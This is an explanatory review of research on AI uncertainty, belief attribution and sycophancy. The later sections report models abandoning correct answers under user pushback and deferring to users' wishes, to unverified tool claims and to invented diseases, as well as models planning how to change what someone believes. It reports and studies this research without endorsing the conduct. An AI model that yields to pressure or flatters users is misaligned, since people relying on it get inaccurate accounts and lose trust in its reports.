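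On multiple-choice general knowledge questions, models tended to be more uncertain where people were, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. It was very weak on questions of opinion, and almost disappeared when people and models answered general knowledge questions without being given options. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, although the largest in the study had only 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the models' uncertainty less like people's and, on multiple-choice questions, less well calibrated.

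The models' internal activity contained more information about people's uncertainty than their word probabilities did. For one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, predictions based on internal activity had a correlation of about 0.6 with people's uncertainty, compared with at most 0.32 for its word probabilities.

On the general knowledge questions, the models were also better calibrated than the people by most measures. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.21 to 0.23 for people on multiple-choice questions, while every model had a gap of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure. But this comparison favors the models, because nobody asked the people how confident they were. Their confidence was inferred from how their answers split, so a 50–50 split between two options counts as uncertainty even if everyone who answered was sure.

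Good calibration also doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, most scores were between 0.70 and 0.85.

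The researchers simulated a well-calibrated system with a score of 0.71 that got 75 of every 100 questions right. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would have to withhold about 39 of the 75 right ones. Even with a score of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and this loss would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* gives an example from a 2026 experiment, in which an AI system's own uncertainty determined when it hedged its messages. It hedged on 29 wrong turns, but also on 13 right ones.

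Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. They recommend that a model give uncertain answers with an honest hedge instead of withholding them. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. A person could still disagree and be right, but would at least know that the answer wasn't a guess.

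### How often models guess

Many of the answers AI models give are guesses. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, and calls the result the hallucination rate. A model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%.

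In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with a modest gain in accuracy. The firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

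These differences affect how seriously a person should take a model's contradiction. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a guessing rate of 59% and the other 4%, the first also gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2. So 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 3% of the second's.

A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't prove that it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, came first in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis with a rate of 1%. Argon's 4% would count against the conjecture by Yona and colleagues only if the model reached it without declining many questions it could have answered correctly.

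### Are credence and risk different things?

Some researchers doubt that a person's probability and a model's are the same kind of thing. Kejriwal (2026), in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, divides uncertainty into four kinds:

| | Internal | Communicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Bayesian credence | Hedges in words |
| Model | Frequentist risk | Language shaped by people's preferences |

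Kejriwal argues that people assign uncertainty through a grounded understanding of causes, while models do so by minimizing risk over their training data. When a model trained on people's ratings hedges, people take the hedge for a statement of belief, although it reflects a penalty from training.

Risk, in this sense, is the average penalty for a model's errors. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose 30% of the alarms that look alike to a model are leaks. If the model always gives a leak a probability of 30%, its average penalty is 0.61. If it always gives 50%, the penalty is 0.69, and if it always gives 10%, it is 0.76. The penalty is lowest at exactly 30%. Training reduces risk, and in doing so can produce a model that gives a probability that a particular alarm means a leak. That probability can contradict the caretaker's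 5%.

Frequentists interpret probabilities as how often something happens and Bayesians interpret them as degrees of belief, but this difference doesn't prevent the comparison either. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* notes that both rely on the same axioms. Babic (2019), in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, measures how risky a set of credences is by how sensitive the person is to different degrees of error, and shows that this risk is a scaled reflection of expected inaccuracy. This risk differs from a training penalty, but Babic's result shows that having a credence can also involve a risk of error.

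Kejriwal's distinction does matter when the training data differ from the case being judged. A language model learns to predict text, so if 30% of written accounts of alarms go on to describe a leak, training pushes it towards giving that continuation a probability of 30%. The true share of alarms caused by leaks could be 5% if people mostly write about the alarms that turn out to be serious. The caretaker can also reason that an open window will disperse the gas before it reaches the detector, while a program that has only matched past alarms may have no basis for predicting this. These differences are a good reason to ask how each side got its number, but the numbers can still contradict each other.

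The warning about hedges is stronger, because if raters prefer a confident tone, training can remove "probably" from a model's answers without changing the probability behind them. Moore and colleagues found that calibration dropped after instruction tuning, which fits this concern, although they measured word probabilities rather than hedges. The table's description of people is also idealized, since their confidence is often poorly calibrated too.

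Rosa offers a better test of whether a machine is uncertain, based on what the whole system does with the probability. Suppose a neural network gives a claim 85%, and the program around it treats anything above 80% as true. Rosa prefers to say that the system isn't uncertain, because it acts and draws conclusions as if it were sure, rather than that it is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty. Rosa acknowledges the drawback that we can then no longer criticize the system for ignoring its own uncertainty. But the test gives a simple rule for deciding when to treat the uncertainty of one part as the uncertainty of the whole system.

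By this test, a number that comes from minimizing risk is real uncertainty if it makes the system hesitate, look for more evidence or weigh the consequences of being wrong. The boiler-room system's 69% would pass if the system used it to decide whether an evacuation was justified. If the system instead recorded "leak" as a fact whenever the figure passed 60%, the caretaker would be disagreeing with an accepted fact. Even if she presented evidence that lowered the figure to 61%, the system would act the same way.

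## How well does each side know what the other believes?

Suppose an engineer tells a chat assistant that she believes a crew has replaced a bridge's bearings, but the bridge's monitoring system still lists the original ones. She asks the assistant for the facts on which she and the system disagree. If the assistant wrongly records that she thinks the bearings are original, it will leave them off the list, and she may miss the disagreement. The two sides can also seem to disagree when they don't. The system might call a 1% chance of collapse "possible", and an engineer who also puts the chance at 1% might take the word to mean one in three.

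### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, 13,000 questions that test whether language models can separate what someone believes from what is true. The questions are built from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half the sentences are true, and the researchers made the other half false by changing key details. They put each sentence into 13 templates. Some of the resulting questions are about whether the sentence is true, some are about what a person believes, and some are about what one person knows of another's knowledge, such as whether James knows something if he knows that Mary knows it.

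The simplest belief template is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is the sentence. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, even when p is false, because the user has just said they believe it. Other templates replace "I" with "James" or "Mary".

The final version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Dolan (2025) reports some of the results in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*. GPT-4o was right on 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones. Llama 3.3 70B still got 94.2% of the false beliefs right, but only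 63.6% when the question became "Do I really believe that p?" Suzgun and colleagues say they counted both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct answers to that question, so the model must often have answered "no".

Models did much better on false beliefs when they were somebody else's rather than the user's. Those released from May 2024 onward averaged 95% accuracy on false beliefs held by James or Mary, but 62.6% on the user's own. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), accuracy was lower on false third-person beliefs than on true ones by an average of 15.5% in older models and only 1.6% in newer ones. For first-person beliefs, the drop was 38.6% in older models and 34.3% in newer ones.

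A model can also misjudge what a user believes when the user is right. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models relied on outdated knowledge when a user stated a belief about a recent event. Such a model is wrong about both the event and what the user believes.

### Did the models misunderstand the question?

James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. ChatGPT doesn't acknowledge the belief and instead explains that the figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user.

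But a model that calls the figure a myth may have understood the belief and then corrected it. People seldom state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a listener might take "Do I believe that?" as a request to check the claim. The third-person results support this reading, since a model with no grasp of false belief should also fail when asked about Mary. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School describes the failure as confusing attributing a belief with verifying a fact.

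Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten models with downloadable weights. They first sorted a sample of the models' written reasoning and found that in about 43% of answers the model had checked whether the claim was true. On false beliefs, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Asked whether the user supposed this, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered "no" on the grounds that the Pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim.

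This correlation could have another cause, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. They averaged the results over four ways of stating a belief ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"). With no added instruction, the models correctly answered 48.3% of the questions about false beliefs. An instruction to check the facts lowered this to 37.2%, and an instruction not to check them raised it to 80.7%. Both instructions included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder alone can't explain the difference between their results.

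Here are the results for "believe" in some of the models, as percentages of right answers:

| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

The objection to KaBLE is therefore mostly right, at least for these models. They can report a false belief, and usually do when told not to check whether it's true. Newer models aren't always better at this without the instruction. Qwen 3.5 did no better than Llama 3.3, though it was released well after it. One weakness of the test is that "yes" is always the right answer, so a model that always said yes would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim suggest mixing in questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", but they haven't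 tried this yet. They also didn't test the leading closed models.

Nguyen and Salim tried to reduce the fact-checking by changing the model's internal computation. When a language model computes its next word, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier word contributes. They reduced the answer's attention to the disputed claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at identifying the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved very little or got worse.

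Accuracy depended heavily on the user's wording. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones, and with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher. In the five largest models, accuracy on false beliefs was at least 73% when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, but dropped by 18 to 48 points when they said they were 100% confident. So these models were most likely to deny a false belief when the user was surest of it, which is also when the two sides disagree most.

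If an assistant's summary of a dispute misstates what a user believes, it makes little difference to a user relying on that summary whether the model misunderstood her or was correcting her. Carrasco-Farré recommends that a system first acknowledge what the user believes and then correct it.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Other tests cover more recent models but ask about the beliefs of third parties. FANToM, a benchmark from 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave partway through, so that some of them miss information. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several questions about who knows what. On the strictest score, which counts a question set only if every answer is right, the best model in 2023 scored 12.3% and people scored 87.5%. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun on a sample of 174 of the benchmark's 870 question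 sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the same measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

Some of the errors would matter in a real dispute. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives. Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. In another, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and didn't count someone who had been present as knowing, because he hadn't said anything to show he understood. But the gap between models and people is uncertain, because the rerun used a different marking method from the original study and some of the expected answers are doubtful. In one scenario, Elena has heard about Collin's family's New Year tradition, and Collin later greets Nina as Elena. The benchmark's answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, although he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

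Models can do better than people when the task is to influence what someone believes rather than answer questions about it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would make another party believe a particular thing. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 48% of the time, which was not significantly different from people. A model can therefore be good at working out how to change someone's belief and still deny, in a plain conversation, that the user holds a belief.

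### What people think a model knows

People also misjudge models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) reported experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities it computed. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

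The researchers measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy and how well the readers' confidence did. In all three cases, the model's confidence was the much better match. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, readers' confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they overestimated how often the model was right.

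The size of that error depends partly on which questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions across the range of model confidence, including many that were hard for the models, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions would naturally guess too high.

The discrimination gap is harder to explain in this way, because it doesn't depend on the overall level of people's ratings. It compares how well the model's confidence and readers' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. On the usual score, where 0.5 is chance, the model's confidence scored about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, while readers scored only 0.59 or 0.60. Readers who thought they knew a subject well did not do detectably better than the rest. The models' computations contained useful information about which answers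 to doubt, but very little of it reached readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

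Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the ratings from their second experiment, keeping only those where the two happened to match, for example where the model's confidence was low and the answer was worded as unsure. Both gaps were smaller in these ratings, so readers can evidently learn a good deal about a model's confidence from a few words that reflect it accurately.

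That didn't make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell better when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to correct it. An engineer who can inspect the bearings is in a better position. Matched wording also can't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer, such as an outdated fact, because the wording will then be "I am sure."

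Steyvers and colleagues guess at two reasons why models write more confidently than their own probabilities justify. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed explanations, which would teach models to write persuasively. It may also be that once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it. The experiments didn't test either guess, and all three models are now old. But the effect of length comes from the readers, so newer models won't necessarily remove it.

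### What does "probably" mean?

An honest hedge still fails to convey a belief if the two sides understand it differently. Sherman Kent, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency, asked people decades ago what probabilities they attached to words such as "probable". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that 123 people attached to 17 such expressions with those given by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even". Asking in Chinese instead of English moved GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" by 65 points.

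*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) covers newer systems, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compares the numbers from 0 to 100 that 19 models gave for 11 expressions of probability with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions tended to be higher than people's.

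The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people use the word for chances near zero and others for chances near 50%. An engineer who hears that a collapse is "possible" could therefore misread another engineer as badly as they could misread a model.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words for numbers consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by no more than 4.5 points, and Opus 4.5's by no more than 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano's differed by about 27 points, slightly more than if it had answered 50 every time. A reader could not learn what such a model's words mean, even with long experience of using it.

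These words were presented without context, which can change how a model reads them. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and others, who found earlier that models gave the same expression a higher probability when it described a statement they took to be true. People do this too, but much less. Suppose an engineer tells an assistant that the bearings are "unlikely" to be the original ones, but the assistant's information is that they are. Because it disagrees with her, the assistant may read "unlikely" as a higher probability than she meant and take her to be less sure than she is.

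A mismatch over one word can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a monitoring system has incomplete records and gives a 60% probability that a crew replaced a bridge's bearings. It reports that the bearings have "probably" been replaced, and the engineer takes this to mean 80%. As in the earlier example, the chance of a collapse is 0.5% with new bearings and 5% with old ones, and closing the bridge is worthwhile above 2%. The two figures for the chance of a collapse are:

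System: 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%

Engineer: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The engineer accepts everything the system reported and leaves the bridge open, although the system's own figures favour closing it. If the system also recommends closure, she may think it has exaggerated how bad a collapse would be and start an argument about values, when she only needed the number 60.

Her mistake depends on her own estimate. If she had already arrived at 80% from talking to the crew, she would think the system agreed with her and miss a 20-point difference. If she had arrived at 60%, she would think the system was more confident than she was, even though their estimates were the same.

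Checking the system's record could mislead her further. Suppose it has said "probably" 100 times, meaning 60% each time, and was right in 60 cases. It is perfectly calibrated, but she took "probably" to mean 80%, so she expected it to be right in 80 cases and will conclude that it is overconfident. If she then discounts its numerical estimates as well, she will be correcting for overconfidence it doesn't have.

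The models Petridis and colleagues tested tend to err in the other direction, giving a word a higher probability than people do. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may be more reassured than the model's estimate justifies. Writing "probably (60%)" instead of "probably" would prevent both kinds of misreading, provided the model also acts on the number it gives, as the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment largely did.

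## What does it show when a model changes its answer under contradiction?

A chat assistant says that a bridge has its original bearings. An engineer replies that a crew has replaced them, and the assistant changes its answer. It may have learned something from her, since she may have watched the work. Or it may have deferred to her and would have done so even if she had been guessing. Researchers call it in-context updating when a model revises an answer because of information supplied in the conversation. Factual sycophancy is a failure of that process, in which a model adopts a user's false claim beyond what the evidence for it warrants.

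Sometimes the answer only seems to have changed. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted challenges. They sorted the challenges into six types, by whether the user disputed the claim itself, its evidence, its fit with established knowledge, the model's competence or the model's right to give advice, or objected that its advice could do harm. They then recorded what happened to the original claim in each reply, whom the reply treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially and what support it offered.

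The replies validated the user 85% of the time but kept the original claim 65% of the time. About a third contained an apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim, compared with 68% of the replies without one. An apology is weak evidence that a model has revised its claim. Models dropped the claim without offering another in 15% of replies and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek's 7B model in 40%. About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right, so few of them needed to change after a challenge.

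### How far should one claim move an answer?

A model should weigh a person's claim by how often that person is right. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the bearings are original, and a user says that they are new. She is right about such things 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. She is therefore four times as likely to say the bearings are new if they are (80%) as if they aren't (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds that they are new rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The model should become much less sure but still answer "original". It should switch only for someone who is right more than 90% of the time. If the user merely repeats her claim, the probability should stay at 31%.

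In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change of answer by the support available when the model makes it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. A model can have good evidence for an answer that is wrong, or guess one that is right.

### A stranger's opinion as a control

Since a user's opinion can be evidence, a model that moves towards it may be reasoning correctly. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, distinguish this from deference to the user by comparing the effects of the user's opinion and somebody else's. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end, using three versions of a prompt. The first mentions no opinion, the second says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces the name with "I". Any change in the model's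 answer between the first and second versions is a response to hearing an opinion at all, and any further change in the third is a response to the opinion being the user's.

These movements are in log-odds. GPT-4o mini moved 0.32 towards the third party's opinion, and a further 0.08 when the opinion was the user's. Llama 3.2 3B moved 0.08 away from the third party's opinion, but attributing the opinion to the user added 0.62 in its favour. Starting from a probability of 50%, an extra 0.08 gives 52% and an extra 0.62 gives 65%. Without the third party, the test would have shown fairly similar results for the two models, 0.40 and 0.55, even though most of GPT-4o mini's movement did not depend on who held the opinion.

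The control isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, so the model may already be deferring somewhat to the user in the second version. The user's opinion may also deserve more weight than a stranger's. An engineer asking about her own bridge probably knows more about it than someone identified only as Emily, and a model that allowed for this would show a user effect without making a mistake.

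Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' final probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gave from the models' own estimates. When a model had updated too little on the other evidence, the user's opinion usually moved it closer to the calculated probability, though for no good reason. But the calculation leaves out the opinion itself, so a model that gave the opinion some justified weight could be scored as making an error.

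They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of the third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had largely stopped favouring the user, but an unsupported opinion still swayed it considerably.

### Users, experts and textbooks

Shapira and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took hard multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. For each question, they varied only who was said to have made the claim.

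The models followed wrong claims from every kind of source. They followed an unnamed acquaintance least, the user somewhat more, and experts, textbooks or several agreeing sources far more. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

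Models shifted especially far toward an answer returned by a lookup tool. But most shifted nearly as far when the user only said that a tool had returned it, so they gave little weight to the chance that the user had misread or invented the result.

In a further test, half the questions were ones that the model had first got wrong, and for these the user or source endorsed the right answer. The table gives how often each Claude model adopted the suggested answer:

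| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These averages combine good changes with bad ones, so 78% isn't the rate at which Sonnet gave up correct answers. Opus would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rarely changed its answer for a credible source, even when the source was right. A model that resists every contradiction keeps its errors too, as the chatbots that denied Maduro's capture did.

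Opus's caution might still be reasonable in ordinary use, because the "textbook" in these prompts is just a sentence about what a textbook contains, which anyone could type. Shapira and colleagues don't try to settle how much weight such a sentence deserves. They show that instructions against sycophancy made models less responsive to both users and credible sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user. Across the four models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

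### Removing a thousand weights

The two kinds of movement could go together without sharing any machinery. To find out, Shapira and colleagues altered two small models whose weights are public, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases for each in which the model had given in to a user. For every eligible weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change ℓ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its response:

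change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in every ten million weights.

On new questions, Llama gave in to the user in 38% of cases, down from 57%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. Scores on reading, general knowledge and programming tests changed little.

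The altered models also responded less to credible sources, although the 512 cases had included none. When Llama was wrong and a credible source gave the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.1 before the change but only 2.9 after it, so Llama lost about half of a useful response along with the harmful one.

When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. A more precise method might therefore reduce deference to users while preserving more of the useful updating.

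### Do models seek approval?

Sycophancy is usually explained as approval-seeking. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer the ones that agree with them, so training rewards agreement. Leona Verdadero, lead author of a UNESCO report on AI and climate science, takes this view in TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, where she calls the incentive to agree a design flaw.

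If a model agrees in order to please the user, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models that only correctness counted, and that either the user would see the answer and might respond, or only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models had registered who would see the answer, because they used that information in a separate task where one choice earned points only if the user received the reply.

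This is good evidence against calculated flattery, but the behaviour could still have originated in approval. Training may have taught the models a habit of agreeing with users, which they follow no matter who is watching. That habit could also explain why they give a user more weight than an acquaintance.

Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with the idea that models treat a user's words as evidence. The researchers also tried prompts in which the user only wished for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by the wrong option. Although a wish is not evidence about a fact, these prompts changed 58% of Llama's correct answers and 74% of Qwen's, while statements of belief changed 57% and 51%. The models may have taken the wish as an instruction. Removing the 1,000 weights also reduced the effect of wishes, to 39% for Llama and 36% for Qwen, so those weights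 may support a tendency to choose whichever option the prompt favours, whether or not there is good reason to.

### Objections with nothing behind them

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases. Another language model played the patient, who described the symptoms and then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three more messages without adding any symptoms. The models adopted that diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. When the patient insisted on a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma 3 27B adopted it in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

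In another 19.5% of conversations, the models moved to a third diagnosis that the patient hadn't suggested. When the patient only expressed doubt, without naming any disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time on average. Most models changed it far less often after a neutral follow-up question. Doubt from somebody well informed should lower a model's confidence, but these models moved too far. When the patient suggested a close alternative, their accuracy on one set of exam-style cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. Extended reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had switched it off.

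A model's sycophancy score depends heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's close alternative in 10.7% of conversations, but it adopted users' suggestions 78% of the time in the multiple-choice test. In that test, it had to reply with a single letter, and half of the suggestions were correct.

The UNESCO report, written with University College London and released in November 2026, found a similar weakness on climate science. According to Down To Earth's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, researchers challenged 15 models on established claims that the models had first judged correctly. Under sustained disagreement, every model abandoned some of its correct judgments, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About 80% of the concessions came at the first objection, which TechCentral.ie misreports as eight out of ten systems changing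 their responses.

In allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), the challenges began with simple disagreement and went on to claimed expertise and then invented evidence. Many answers changed before anyone had offered a reason. This doesn't show that mild disagreement works better than credentials or evidence, because it was tried first on every answer, including the ones that were easiest to change.

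### When a doctor and a model disagree

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 versions of eight models responded to good and bad advice on 61 published hospital cases. When models first saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, they included the right one in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When they first saw a misleading list that left out the right diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often. Part of the gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the right diagnosis.

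The researchers then had a clinician argue against the model's chosen diagnosis. Sometimes the clinician argued for the right diagnosis against a model that was wrong, and sometimes for a plausible wrong one against a model that was right. Their results make it possible to work out what a change of answer is worth as evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that she or the model is right, and that one of them must be. The last column gives the probability that she is right once the model has come round to her view:

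| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Doctor's probability after a switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | about 26% | about 6% | 81% |

GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right, because it changed its answer for nearly everyone who contradicted it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning rarely changed its diagnosis, so a change is stronger evidence that she is right. But if it keeps its diagnosis, that is only weak evidence that she is wrong, because it also did so about three-quarters of the time when clinicians were right. In that case, the probability that she is right falls only from 50% to 44%.

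A rationale from the clinician didn't affect all models the same way. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 gave up a right diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave a rationale for the wrong one and 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with a rationale and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a rationale may prompt Claude to examine the argument, while Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment.

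They also found that when the clinician began by admitting a lack of confidence, three models recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading lists, and kept the benefit of expert lists. This is more encouraging than the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found. One reason may be that a model can check each diagnosis on a list against the case, so the list can help even if the model gives the clinician's judgment little weight.

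### What agreement does to the person

A person can also give too much weight to a model's agreement. If a doctor tells a model her diagnosis and the model repeats it, she may mistake this for a second opinion and count her own judgment twice.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly. In their account, the person tells the chatbot her current hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it. She assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world, so each one makes her more confident.

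Suppose a user has to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, using whole numbers from 1 to 20. She gives a 60% probability to "the numbers go up by twos" and 40% to "all three are even", which is the true rule. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. Only 16 sequences go up by twos, while 1,000 consist of three even numbers in any order, with repeats allowed. If she thinks the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule, the probability of seeing 8-10-12 is 1/16 if the rule is "up by twos" and 1/1,000 if it is "all even". The likelihood ratio is 62.5, so her confidence in the wrong rule rises from 60% to about 99%.

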